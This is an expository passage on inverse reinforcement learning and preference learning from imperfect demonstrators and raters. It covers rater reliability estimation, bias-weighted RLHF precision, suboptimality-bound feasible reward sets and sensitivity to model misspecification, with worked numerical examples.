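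Labelled failures are another source of evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extended maximum-entropy IRL to demonstrations labelled as successes or failures. As Brown and colleagues describe it, the learner matches the feature expectations of the successes while avoiding those of the failures. For example, if the burnt cakes all spent longer in the oven than the good ones, the learner can infer that the extra time is bad. The method requires a reward that is linear in known features.

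More recent methods are designed to need fewer judgements. LEOS-IL (2026) infers similar scores from the recordings, so an expert only has to check a few actions. Pan and colleagues also describe a method that finds good demonstrations from a few quality labels, and another that learns a reward from human preferences between pairs of recordings. The second method uses this reward to weight the demonstrations and to select the learner's own good runs for further training.

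Pan and colleagues also show that even exact confidence scores do not guarantee a good policy. A learner that uses the scores as a reward may keep repeating a few high-scoring actions instead of completing the task. For example, a robot cook might keep whisking because good cooks whisk well, and never put the cake in the oven.

### Raters make mistakes too

The person who supplies the rankings, scores or labels may also be unskilled. However, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that feedback is much easier to give than demonstrations and doesn't require near-optimal performance from the person giving it. For example, judging whether a robot has poured a drink well takes less skill than steering its arm to pour one.

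Comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when the person is no more precise in making them. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, comparisons revealed more about the reward when both had the same low precision, while demonstrations revealed more at high precision. One likely reason is that a comparison can add up many small differences. Suppose a person with a precision of 0.1 faces 20 choices, each between two options that differ in value by 1. In a demonstration, they pick the better option 52% of the time. If they instead compare a run of 20 good choices with a run of 20 bad ones, the runs differ in value by 20, and they prefer the better run 88% of the time. This single comparison provides about as much evidence of which option is better as 300 demonstrated choices.

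Real raters can still be unreliable. To test T-REX with human rankings, Brown, Goo and colleagues paid online workers to compare pairs of Atari recordings. They collected six answers for each pair, used the most common one, and dropped pairs with a tie or a majority for "Not Sure". The resulting labels were right for only 63% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the game. If the workers made their mistakes independently, 63% would mean that each was right only about 55% of the time. The workers may instead have been more accurate than that but tended to make mistakes on the same pairs.

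T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games with these labels. In a separate test with a simulated robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. It is therefore fairly robust to mistakes, at least as measured by the trained policy's performance. But it treats every rater's answers as equally reliable, just as naive pooling does with demonstrators.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

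A learner can estimate each rater's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. The classic method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979) and applies when several observers judge the same cases. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's. It estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, makes a new guess that gives reliable observers more weight, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

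With three raters who each choose between two options, simple algebra shows why this works. Suppose that each option is equally likely to be right, that the raters make mistakes independently, and that rater k is right with probability p_k. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a_12 is how often raters 1 and 2 agree, then

2a_12 − 1 = (2p_1 − 1)(2p_2 − 1),

and similar equations hold for the other two pairs. That makes three equations for three unknown probabilities. For example, suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 56%. The left sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.64, so rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 60% for rater 3.

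These estimates can overturn a majority. If rater 1 chooses A and the other two choose B, the first rater's choice gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and the others' choices give odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 for B. Multiplying the odds for B gives 6 to 1, so A is still favoured by 9 to 6, a probability of 60%.

Taking the square root also allows a second solution, in which the raters are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. To rule it out, the learner has to assume that raters usually do better than chance, much as LEOS-IL needs an expert to say which of its two policies is the good one. The raters' errors must also be independent, because raters who make the same errors look reliable. If raters 2 and 3 always gave the same answer and were right 60% of the time, the calculation would put their accuracy at 100% and that of the rater who is right 90% of the time at 58%.

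In preference learning, a model can give each rater a precision instead of a fixed error rate. The probability that rater k prefers recording j to recording i is then

1 / (1 + exp(−β_k (R(τ_j) − R(τ_i)))),

so a rater makes fewer mistakes when the recordings differ more in quality. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, cite Barnett and colleagues (2023) and Yamagata and colleagues (2024) as work that varies β to account for differences between raters.

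As with demonstrators, a researcher can infer only the ratios between raters' precisions from their answers, and only if the raters face overlapping sets of choices. Demonstrators may never face the same choice, but the researcher can send every rater the same pairs of recordings.

Fitting a separate precision for each rater does not account for differing tastes. If most raters prefer a fast robot and one prefers a gentle robot, the disagreement may be fitted as low precision for that one rater. Their judgments would then have little influence on the learned reward, even though they judged every recording correctly by their own standard.

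### Specialised raters and whom to ask

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied raters whose precision depends on the question. They defined expertise as the ability to judge recordings reliably by one's own preferences, and replaced β_k with a function β_k(i, j) of the two recordings being compared. They simulated four raters, each an expert on a different region of the task, whose precision declined outside that region. They then ran an algorithm that learns from human preferences, sending each question either to a random rater or to the rater most precise on that question. The table shows the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

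| Task | Random rater | Best rater for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 396 (338) | 756 (334) |
| Walking | 259 (186) | 890 (95) |

Asking the right rater made a very large difference in the walking task. The result for pole balancing is less certain because the runs varied so much. Both results show how much choosing the rater perfectly could help, since the simulation gave the algorithm each rater's precision. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that knowing this is impossible with real people.

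Some questions fall outside everyone's expertise. If one judge knows pastry and another knows sauces, neither is well placed to say whether an excellent tart is better than a mediocre curry. To avoid such questions, Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave priority to pairs of similar recordings. This helped slightly in the walking task but reduced the reward for pole balancing to 580, possibly because some pairs were too alike to teach the learner much. Choosing similar pairs for which the learner's value estimates were uncertain worked better, with rewards of 794 for balancing and 939 for walking.

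Comparing pastries only with pastries and sauces only with sauces doesn't reveal how much a better pastry is worth relative to a better sauce. This is the same problem as the missing exchange rate between safety and speed. To recover the reward, somebody has to answer questions that involve both pastries and sauces, even if their answers are noisy.

A learner that knows how precise its raters are can also judge how much each answer is worth. When two recordings differ in value by 1, one answer from a rater with a precision of 3 provides about as much evidence as 22 answers from a rater with a precision of 0.5. But the learner has to use some questions to find out who is precise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest measuring how much a rater's answers vary across similar questions, or training a model of expertise alongside the reward. They report that their first attempts suggested the problem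 was hard. Variation in answers would reveal careless raters but not those who consistently make the same mistake.

### A precision for each answer

Companies that build language models often train them on people's preferences between pairs of answers, usually with one fixed precision for all raters and questions. Horter and colleagues proposed in May 2026 to set the precision separately for each comparison. A second language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner sets

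β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is the threshold at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a precision of 0.98 and a choice with a 90% probability gets 0.02.

One of their examples is the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the second model, a rater's precision depends on the answer as well as the question, so a rater who answers correctly keeps a high precision. Earlier methods that adjusted β only for the difficulty of the question would have discounted that rater's answer along with the wrong ones.

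Horter and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, one with 205 questions and the other with about 30,000. They simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. A language model trained with the adjusted precisions chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained in the usual way and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

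Precision weights each answer's vote, so the learner favours the correct answers only if their precision is more than three times that of the biased ones. If the second model estimates a 90% probability of bias for biased choices and 10% for correct ones, the precision ratio is about 55 to 1. If it estimates only 55% and 45%, the ratio is 1.6 to 1, and the learner still favours the biased answers.

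The method is better understood as a filter that gives less weight to answers the second model scores as biased than as a measure of the rater's precision, because the adjusted β depends on which answer the rater gave. In a proper model of choice, the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1. With a β of 0.98 for the correct answer and 0.02 for the biased one, and a difference in value of 1, the probabilities are about 73% and 50%, which add up to more than 1.

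The filter therefore depends on how well the second model detects bias. For the larger set of questions, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases that this model systematically got backwards, and reversed its judgements for those. This correction is possible for the puzzle about Linda because the puzzle has a right answer. When people disagree about how blunt or cautious a language model should be, there may be no right answer, and the second model could misclassify an unusual preference as a bias.

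## Bounds on suboptimality in place of a model of mistakes

Discounting biased answers requires some way to recognise a bias. Another approach assumes only a limit on how much reward people's mistakes lose, without describing the mistakes themselves. A restaurant manager may not know whether a cook slips up, has odd tastes or follows bad habits, but she may still be confident that his mistakes cost at most a tenth of the day's takings. The learner is given such a limit, the *suboptimality bound* ε, and keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal by at most ε.

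### The feasible reward set as a list of constraints

For one optimal demonstrator with occupancy measure d, the feasible reward set contains every reward r under which no other policy earns more:

r·d′ − r·d ≤ 0 for every policy's occupancy measure d′.

If the demonstrator may lose up to ε, the 0 on the right becomes ε. With K demonstrators, each with a bound of their own, the set is

R = {r : SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for k = 1, …, K}.

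A reward has to satisfy every demonstrator's constraint to stay in the set, so each new demonstrator can remove rewards but never add any.

All of these inequalities are linear in r, but there is one for every policy, which is far too many to list. Kim and colleagues replace them with a much shorter list by introducing one extra unknown v(s) for each state, which must be at least as large as the state's best attainable value:

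- v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (average v of the next state), for every state and action
- (1 − γ) × (average v of the starting state) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k, for every demonstrator

A reward belongs to the set if and only if some v satisfies both conditions. For a grid with 400 squares and five actions, the problem has 2,400 unknowns, which a standard linear programming solver can handle.

### An example with three actions

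Suppose there is one state with three actions, and the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. With a single state, the occupancy measure is the probability of each action. The first demonstrator takes actions 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, and the second does the same with actions 1 and 3. Each has a suboptimality bound of 0.2.

| Reward for actions 1, 2 and 3 | Best return | First demonstrator's shortfall | Second demonstrator's shortfall | In the set? |
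|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.27, 0.46, 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.095 | 0.19 | Yes |

The second demonstrator alone rules out the second reward, because that demonstrator never takes action 2 and would lose too much if it were that valuable. The third reward also makes action 2 the best, but by a smaller margin, so it stays in the set. The constraints don't require the action the demonstrators share to be the best. The set even contains a reward of about (0.07, 0.47, 0.47), under which that action is the worst of the three.

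### Weaker demonstrators beside an optimal one

*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, and knows which is which. The paper's example is a racing team with professionals, test drivers and young talents. Its bound on the weaker demonstrators' loss is stricter than Kim and colleagues' because it applies from every possible starting state, not just on average.

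In the park, an optimal walker who always takes the path shows only that the mud penalty is at least 2 when the café is worth 8. Suppose a second walker always crosses the field, and we know she loses at most 1.5 per trip by doing so. With a mud penalty of p, the path is worth 1 and the field 2 − p/2, so she loses p/2 − 1. The penalty is therefore at most 5, and the two walkers' choices together limit it to between 2 and 5.

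More generally, take an action that the optimal demonstrator avoids, and let its cost be the return lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. If a weaker demonstrator takes this action with probability p each time she is in that state, and is there n times on average (discounting later visits), the cost can be at most

ε / (n × p).

An action that the demonstrator takes half the time in a state she visits once can be at most 2ε worse than the optimal action. The constraint gives no information about actions she never takes. A weaker demonstrator is therefore most useful when she behaves very differently from the optimal one but still achieves nearly the same return.

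In the paper's simplest example, the optimal demonstrator takes the first of two actions and a weaker demonstrator takes the second. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1. Since the first action is optimal, its reward must be at least as large as the second's, which leaves half of all possible reward pairs. A bound of 0.5 on the weaker demonstrator's suboptimality removes a quarter of the remaining pairs, and a bound of 0.1 would remove about four-fifths of them.

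A lower bound on a demonstrator's loss also constrains the reward, which must make her actions worse than optimal by at least that amount. With such bounds, very bad demonstrators become the most informative. If the walker who crosses the field loses at least 0.5 per trip, the mud penalty is at least 3. If she loses exactly 1, the penalty is exactly 4.

### How much data the weaker demonstrators require

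Poiani and colleagues also ask how much data a learner needs to estimate the feasible set. They let the learner query any state and action, and each query returns a next state and one action from every demonstrator. For some problems with S states and A actions, estimating the set to within h requires a number of queries at least proportional to

S²A / (h²(1 − γ)²).

Learning from an optimal demonstrator alone already has this requirement, so adding weaker demonstrators does not reduce the number of queries needed and can increase it. If p is the smallest non-zero probability with which any weaker demonstrator takes an action, and the largest suboptimality bound, ε, is below p, some problems need at least a number of queries proportional to ε²S / (h²p³). Halving p while the other quantities stay fixed multiplies this number by eight.

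This is because the cap on an action's cost has p in the denominator. If the bound is 0.05 and a demonstrator takes an action 10% of the time, the action's cost is at most 0.5, but a learner that estimates the frequency as 5% from a small sample will put the cap at 1. Querying every state and action equally often is nearly optimal when ε is at most p, but the learner has to know p to decide when to stop.

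They illustrate the shrinkage with a small model of forest management that has 10 states and two actions. The weaker demonstrators were the intermediate policies a planning algorithm produced before reaching the optimal one. Without these demonstrators, an avoided action could reduce value by up to 10, but including them made this limit much lower for many states and actions. The limits estimated from samples were almost identical to the exact ones. However, the researchers calculated each suboptimality bound from the true reward, which a real learner would not have.

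### Bounds from a known cause

Poiani and colleagues give three formulas that bound a demonstrator's suboptimality without using the reward. Each requires knowing why the demonstrator is suboptimal. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 suboptimality cannot exceed 10.

The first formula applies to a demonstrator who plans perfectly for the same reward but is wrong about how actions change the state. The bound is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in her transition probabilities, summed over next states. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 180, so the bound is below 10 only if she misplaces less than about 3% of the probability.

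The second covers a demonstrator who uses a different discount factor γ′, and gives a bound of 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). Someone who discounts at 0.88 instead of 0.9 loses at most 3.3. At 0.8 the bound is 10, which rules out no possible loss.

The third bound covers a demonstrator whose action probabilities are close to the optimal ones. If the absolute differences in each state add up to at most x, the published bound on the loss is x/(1 − γ). This is wrong because the proof treats the next state as independent of the action. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a walker on a cliff path earns 1 for every safe step and nothing after a fall. If she slips on 10% of her steps, the differences add up to 0.2, so the published bound is 2. She actually earns 4.7 instead of 10, a loss of 5.3. A valid bound is x / (2(1 − γ)²), but here it equals 10, the most she could lose, so it is uninformative.

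### When nobody is optimal

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator and keep only the bounds. They prove that a new demonstrator with occupancy measure d′ and bound ε′ shrinks the set exactly when

ε′ < the largest SubOpt(r, d′) among the rewards r still in the set.

To shrink the set of rewards, the second demonstrator must stand to lose more than her bound allows under some reward still in it. In the three-action example, the first demonstrator leaves the reward (0.3, 0.7, 0) in the set. The second would lose 0.55 under it, which is the most she would lose under any remaining reward, so she shrinks the set if her bound is below 0.55.

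Checking this condition means searching the whole set. They also give a quicker test, which takes the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that nobody had visited and divides it by the number of pairs already visited. The bound passes if it is below the result. For the second demonstrator the result is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so her bound of 0.2 passes. The test is very demanding in larger problems, because a bound of 0.1 can pass only while the earlier demonstrators have visited fewer than ten pairs.

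Shrinking the set is useful only if the remaining rewards agree with the truth. Kim and colleagues measure this by the worst case. If d* is the truly optimal behaviour, then

Gap = the largest SubOpt(r, d*) among the rewards r in the set.

A gap of 0 means d* is optimal under every surviving reward. In the three-action example, if action 1 is truly the best, the gap is 0.4, which comes from the reward (0.07, 0.47, 0.47).

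### Two guarantees

Both guarantees assume that the bounds are correct, so the true reward is in the set. The first one is

Gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d is any demonstrator's occupancy measure, ε is that demonstrator's bound, and ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the differences between d and d* over all states and actions. A weighted average of several demonstrators also works, with the same average of their bounds. Under any surviving reward, d is within ε of the best return. No reward exceeds 1, so the return of d* can be lower than that of d by at most the difference between them. For example, a demonstrator who takes the right one of three actions 95% of the time and has a bound of 0.05 guarantees a gap of at most 0.15. The two demonstrators in the three-action example guarantee only 1.2, which is no guarantee because the gap can never exceed 1.

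The second guarantee is meant for groups in which nobody is close to optimal. Take a false reward r̃ under which d* loses more than δ. The theorem requires some demonstrator k, and some reward r′ that makes d* optimal, for which

(r̃ − r′)·(d* − d_k) > 0 and ε_k − δ ≤ SubOpt(r′, d_k) ≤ ε_k.

Under r′, demonstrator k's suboptimality is already within δ of her limit. Switching to r̃ increases the lead of d* over her, and d* itself falls short of the best by more than δ. Her suboptimality under r̃ therefore exceeds her limit, so her constraint excludes r̃. If every such r̃ has a demonstrator like this, the gap is at most δ.

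This condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Because d* is optimal under r′, its return there is at least demonstrator k's, so the condition requires its return to be strictly higher than hers under r̃. But some false rewards are positive only for actions that d* never takes and zero for all others. Under these rewards d* has a return of 0, so it cannot outperform any demonstrator. In the three-action example, (0, 1, 0) is such a reward, and d* falls 1 short of the optimum under it. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee a gap smaller than 1, whoever the demonstrators are.

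Wide coverage cannot be enough, as near-constant rewards show. The bounds never rule out a constant reward, because no demonstrator loses anything under it. If all the bounds are above 0, they also allow rewards close to the constant one, including some that slightly favour a wrong action, such as (0.27, 0.46, 0.27). In general, the gap is at least as large as the smallest bound, provided that some policy can spend that share of its time on an action that d* avoids. Kim and colleagues present their second theorem as a way to achieve exact recovery without a near-optimal demonstrator, but in such problems the gap cannot reach 0 unless some demonstrator has a bound of 0. Additional demonstrators can still rule out many false rewards.

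### Where likelihood and rankings go wrong

The case for constraints is stronger when they are compared with methods that add up evidence. In the earlier example of a good demonstrator outvoted by bad ones, suppose the good one takes the right action 90% of the time and has a bound of 0.1, while the bad ones always take the wrong action and have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing. The good demonstrator's bound limits the wrong action's advantage to 0.11, no matter how many bad demonstrators join. A maximum-entropy learner with fixed precisions of 3 for the good demonstrator and 0.5 for each bad one gives the wrong action an advantage of at least 0.5 once there are a dozen bad demonstrators.

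Kim and colleagues fix the precisions in advance. Estimating them would not help, because the learner could fit the recordings best by treating the bad demonstrators as perfect and the good one as random.

Their counterexample for rankings has three actions. The best demonstrator always takes action 1, two middling ones almost always take action 2, and the worst always takes action 3. The learner is given three comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the worst. It fits rewards that must sum to 1, using the same ranking loss as T-REX and D-REX. Two of the comparisons favour action 2 over action 3 and only one favours action 1 over action 3, so the learner assigns all the reward to action 2.

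This result depends on the ranking omitting the two comparisons between the best demonstrator and the middling ones. If the ranking included them, the same loss would give all the reward to action 1. The learner that uses bounds receives a bound of 0 for the best demonstrator, and so is given the information that she is optimal. The example shows that partial rankings can mislead, but the two learners do not start from the same information.

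### Choosing one reward

A planner needs a single reward, and a linear program with no further instructions might return the constant one. Kim and colleagues therefore add a baseline policy that is clearly worse than the demonstrators, such as random choice, and pick the reward in the set that maximises

r·(d̄ − d_base),

where d̄ is the average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures. In the three-action example with a random baseline, this picks (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the planner takes action 1.

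The constraints don't depend on how many demonstrators make a mistake, but this rule does, because it uses the average. Suppose a third demonstrator always takes action 2 and has a bound of 1. The set stays the same, but the rule now picks about (0.47, 0.47, 0.07), a tie between actions 1 and 2. If the first two demonstrators had bounds of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the rule would pick (0.47, 0.53, 0) and the planner would take action 2. Leaving demonstrators with very loose bounds out of the average would avoid this error.

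Kim and colleagues also suggest requiring a margin against actions that no demonstrator took. This removes rewards that make untested behaviour look attractive. But it would push the learner away from the true reward if the best action is one that nobody tried, like the trick T-REX's policy discovered in Q*bert.

### The experiments

In the grid with 20 portals, Kim and colleagues recorded 100 runs of 40 steps from each demonstrator and averaged the results over 20 random maps. Every demonstrator had a bound of 0.1, including the one who knew all 20 portals. With that bound, the truly optimal behaviour must fall short by at least 0.1 under some surviving reward. Yet with twenty demonstrators, it fell short under the chosen rewards by only 0.043 in one version and 0.002 in the other. These small shortfalls must be due in large part to the selection rule. The experiment is good evidence that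 the bounds and selection rule work well together when demonstrators' strengths complement each other. It does not test whether knowing each person's skill helps, because the learner received the same bound for everyone.

For language models, the constraints become penalties in the training loss, because nobody can list every possible text. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 of the five-tool arithmetic problems, again with a bound of 0.1 for each demonstrator. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to five, the share of tests in which the model preferred the correct solution rose from 64% to 75%. The baseline gave the bounds method a considerable advantage over pooling. Demonstrators wrote the placeholder "unknown" for any tool they did not know, and the baseline answer used only this placeholder. Where a tool was needed, one of the five demonstrators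 named it and four wrote the placeholder. Subtracting the baseline leaves a weight of about +1/5 on the right tool and −1/5 on the placeholder, so the baseline supplied the information that the placeholder was a mistake. The pooled model was trained without that information, on data in which the placeholder appeared four times as often as the right tool.

### An unknown bound instead of an unknown skill

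The main objection to this approach is that someone has to supply a bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality, even though the demonstrators' expertise is unknown. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method needs no prior knowledge of expertise, but it assumes a model of how people err, which the bounds make unnecessary.

Ann and Ben show how much depends on this figure. Ann takes the worse route on a quarter of her trips, Ben always crosses the field, and each loses 0.25 per trip. If we know that the café is worth 8, the surviving mud penalties are:

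| Bound for both | Surviving mud penalties |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.9 to 2.4 |
| 0.25 (their true loss) | 1.3 to 4 |
| 0.5 | −1.3 to 6 |

With the correct bound, the true penalty of 4 stays in the range, and the method doesn't require knowing that Ben ignores mud, which is an advantage over pooling. But because the method uses only average losses, the range also includes penalties below 2, for which a planner would walk through the mud. Maximum-entropy fitting recovers the right proportions from Ann's trips alone because it also uses how often she makes each mistake.

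A loose bound is safe but uninformative. At 0.5, the set includes rewards under which mud is pleasant. Poiani and colleagues accept crude overestimates because these can only make the set larger than necessary. A bound that is too tight is more dangerous because it can exclude the true reward. At 0.2, the range looks precise, but every penalty in it is far too small.

At 0.15 the set is empty, which at least reveals the error, but only because we fixed the café's value. In Kim and colleagues' version, the constant reward always satisfies the bounds, so the set is never empty, however wrong the bounds are. With a bound of 0 for both demonstrators in the three-action example, the constant reward is the only reward in the set.

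Their requirement that rewards sum to 1 also fails to give the bound a fixed meaning. The rewards (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.47, 0.27, 0.27) rank all policies the same way, since both are highest for action 1 and equal for the other two. Yet each demonstrator loses 0.2 under the first and 0.1 under the second, so a bound of 0.15 rules out the first but not the second, even though they describe the same preferences.

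If all the bounds are too tight by the same factor, this does little harm in this example, because the selected reward still ranks the actions in the same order and only the differences shrink. Errors in the ratio between bounds are worse. If the first demonstrator has a bound of 0.2 and the second a bound of 0.05, the selection rule picks (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Action 3 then looks almost as good as action 1 and four times as good as action 2, just because the learner believes the person who takes it is more skilled. Ratios between precisions had the same effect on the robot's trade-off between safety and speed.

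### Finding the bounds

Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually lowering them while monitoring constraint violations and performance on validation data. Violations are a poor guide because a nearly constant reward can satisfy any bounds above 0. In the three-action example, the selected reward gives action 1 a lead of 2ε over the others for every ε up to 0.5, with no abrupt change when ε passes the demonstrators' true loss. Validation helps only if there is a way to judge which behaviour is better, such as the correct solutions in the arithmetic test. Kim and colleagues leave a more principled method to future work.

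We cannot infer the bounds from demonstrations alone, because every demonstrator is optimal under a constant reward. Comparing how well people perform can help by ruling out that reward. Suppose we know that the first demonstrator in the three-action example earns at least 0.3 more than a person who always takes action 3. If the second demonstrator's bound is below 0.15, no reward satisfies all the constraints, so the learner can tell that at least one constraint is wrong. Kim and colleagues allow for such comparisons, but someone must know the size of the difference as well as its direction.

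Another option is to measure people's losses on a task with a known reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate precision. The resulting bound may not apply to a different task, because the average loss of someone with a fixed precision depends on how much her options differ in value. A bound measured on one task could easily be five times too loose or too tight on another.

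## Mistakes that a skill parameter does not describe

A suboptimality bound limits how much reward a person loses through mistakes, but it doesn't describe the mistakes. A precision parameter describes random mistakes, and a reward bias describes the pursuit of a slightly different goal. Neither describes the mistakes people make because they undervalue the future, count on good luck or overlook options. For example, someone who undervalues the future can choose badly even with the right goal and no random mistakes.

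### Short-sighted, extreme-focused and over-optimistic people

Ghosal and colleagues tested how far a fitted precision can make up for such faults. Their simulated people chose with a precision of 1, but each had a distorted view of what the actions were worth:

- Short-sighted people used too low a discount factor.
- Extreme-focused people gave too much weight to the most rewarding moment of a route.
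- Over-optimistic people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The simulation multiplied each outcome's probability by exp(τ × its value) and rescaled the results, so a negative τ produced pessimists.

The researchers compared a learner that assumed a precision of 1, one that had fitted the precision beforehand on known rewards, and one that knew the person's exact fault. Fitting the precision lowered regret for short-sighted and extreme-focused people. For over-optimistic people it did no better than assuming 1. Even where fitting helped, the learner that knew the fault often did much better. With a person who was both short-sighted and extreme-focused, regret was 0.37 for the default precision, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for the true model. (The standard errors are about 0.1, so the last two figures may not really differ.)

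A small example shows what a fitted precision can and can't do. A walker can go to a kiosk one step away, which is worth 4 to her, or a café three steps away, which is worth 8. With the correct discount factor of 0.9, the café is worth 5.8 and the kiosk 3.6. But she acts as if the factor were 0.5, which makes the café worth 1 and the kiosk 2. With a precision of 1, she then goes to the kiosk 73% of the time.

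Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and compares the truth with the hypothesis that the kiosk is also worth 8. After five typical choices, the odds favour the false hypothesis by about 300 to 1 if the learner assumes a precision of 1, but only by 2.5 to 1 if it assumes 0.2. The lower precision prevents a confident mistake at this stage, but the evidence still favours the false hypothesis, and after 50 choices the odds for it reach about 9,000 to 1. A low assumed precision therefore suits learners like Ghosal and colleagues', which saw only five demonstrations of each reward. A learner that knew the walker's discount factor and the value of the café could infer from the 73% that the kiosk is worth 4.

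The precision fitted on the calibration rewards also has to work for the new reward. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best-fitting value was nearly the same across rewards for short-sighted people but varied much more for optimists. This makes sense, because optimism only matters when luck affects the reward. Someone who crosses an icy bridge because they think it is safe looks careful if falling in would do little harm, and reckless if it would do a lot.

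When people were extremely optimistic or pessimistic, the Boltzmann model did not fit their behaviour well under any reward. For short-sighted people with a discount factor of 0.1, it fitted closely under almost every reward, so the learner couldn't tell which reward was right.

Asking a demonstrator to compare routes is sometimes easier than modelling the bias in how she chooses them. An optimist's beliefs about luck affect which route she takes, but not how she compares two finished routes whose outcomes she can see.

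Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming the demonstrator follows a Boltzmann choice model harmed inference far more than the demonstrator's particular fault did. Their learner assumed a precision of 10, so some of the harm may have come from overconfidence that fitting the precision would have reduced.

### Which mistakes leave the reward usable

Simulations cover only the faults that somebody thought to simulate. Skalse and Abate instead ask which departures from a model are harmless in general. They treat a behavioural model as a function f that turns a reward into a policy. The demonstrator really behaves according to another function g. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and returns a reward R_h for which

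f(R_h) = g(R*).

The model f is *robust* to g if every reward the learner could return in this way is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in the environment or, more strictly, if they rank all policies the same way.

If only the optimal policies matter, the Boltzmann model tolerates a lot. It is robust whenever the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often in every state. Ann meets this condition, since she takes the better route on three-quarters of her trips in either weather. So does anyone who makes the uniformly random mistakes that ILEED assumes, even if their skill varies by state. Ben fails it on muddy days. (The result assumes that the learner can adjust the reward freely enough to fit the observed policy exactly, which a weighted sum of a few features may not allow.)

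If the whole ranking matters, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about the demonstrator's precision, which must be the same in every state. Suppose three cafés are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a customer, who visits them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that the first is best but ranks the third above the second. This error does no harm while the first café is open, but if that café closes, a robot that uses the inferred reward will take her to the worst of the three.

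The optimality assumption is not robust to any departure from it under either standard. This is a formal reason to prefer a noisy model, even if nobody believes that people make Boltzmann errors.

### Small modelling errors and large reward errors

That analysis treats two rewards as either equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, rewards at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders, and most unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

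If the learner's discount factor differs from the demonstrator's by any amount, however small, the learner can provably return a reward about as far from the truth as an unrelated one. This holds for the optimality, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. It is a problem because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

Potential shaping can turn a small error in the assumed discount factor into a large error in the value of a behavior. Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.50 and returns a reward with a bonus of 500 for stepping into the muddy field and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.50 the two cancel, so no demonstration can provide evidence against them. If the correct factor is 0.51, the discounted penalty is 510 and crossing the field loses 10, while the real difference between the path and the field is about 1.

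A learner that avoids such needless bonuses can do much better. Under the Boltzmann model, one reward that fits the behaviour differs from the true one by

(γ_true − γ_assumed) × (average value of the next state).

In the park, no state is worth more than 8, so a gap of 0.01 changes the reward by at most 0.08. In a long task with a discount factor of 0.99, a state can be worth a hundred times the reward of a single step, so the same gap can produce errors as large as that reward.

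The error does no harm while the learner plans in the same environment with the same wrong discount factor, because the learner then picks the actions that the demonstrator takes most often. It causes harm when somebody corrects the discount factor or uses the learned reward in a new environment.

A wrong model of how actions lead to new states has the same effect. Suppose a step to the right on ice is equally likely to end directly to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so a person who believes the ground is icy would value the step equally under either function. On dry ground, where the step always goes straight, it earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. If the person wrongly believed the ground was icy, a learner that doesn't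 know this can't tell which reward function they had.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed action probabilities can lead to opposite rewards. Someone who very slightly prefers the path might take it on 50.1% of trips, and someone with an equally slight preference for the field might take it on 49.9%, so an error of 0.2 percentage points could make one look like the other. Requiring every reward to have the same overall size does not rule out such faint preferences, because nearly all of a reward's size can consist of shaping that has no effect on behaviour.

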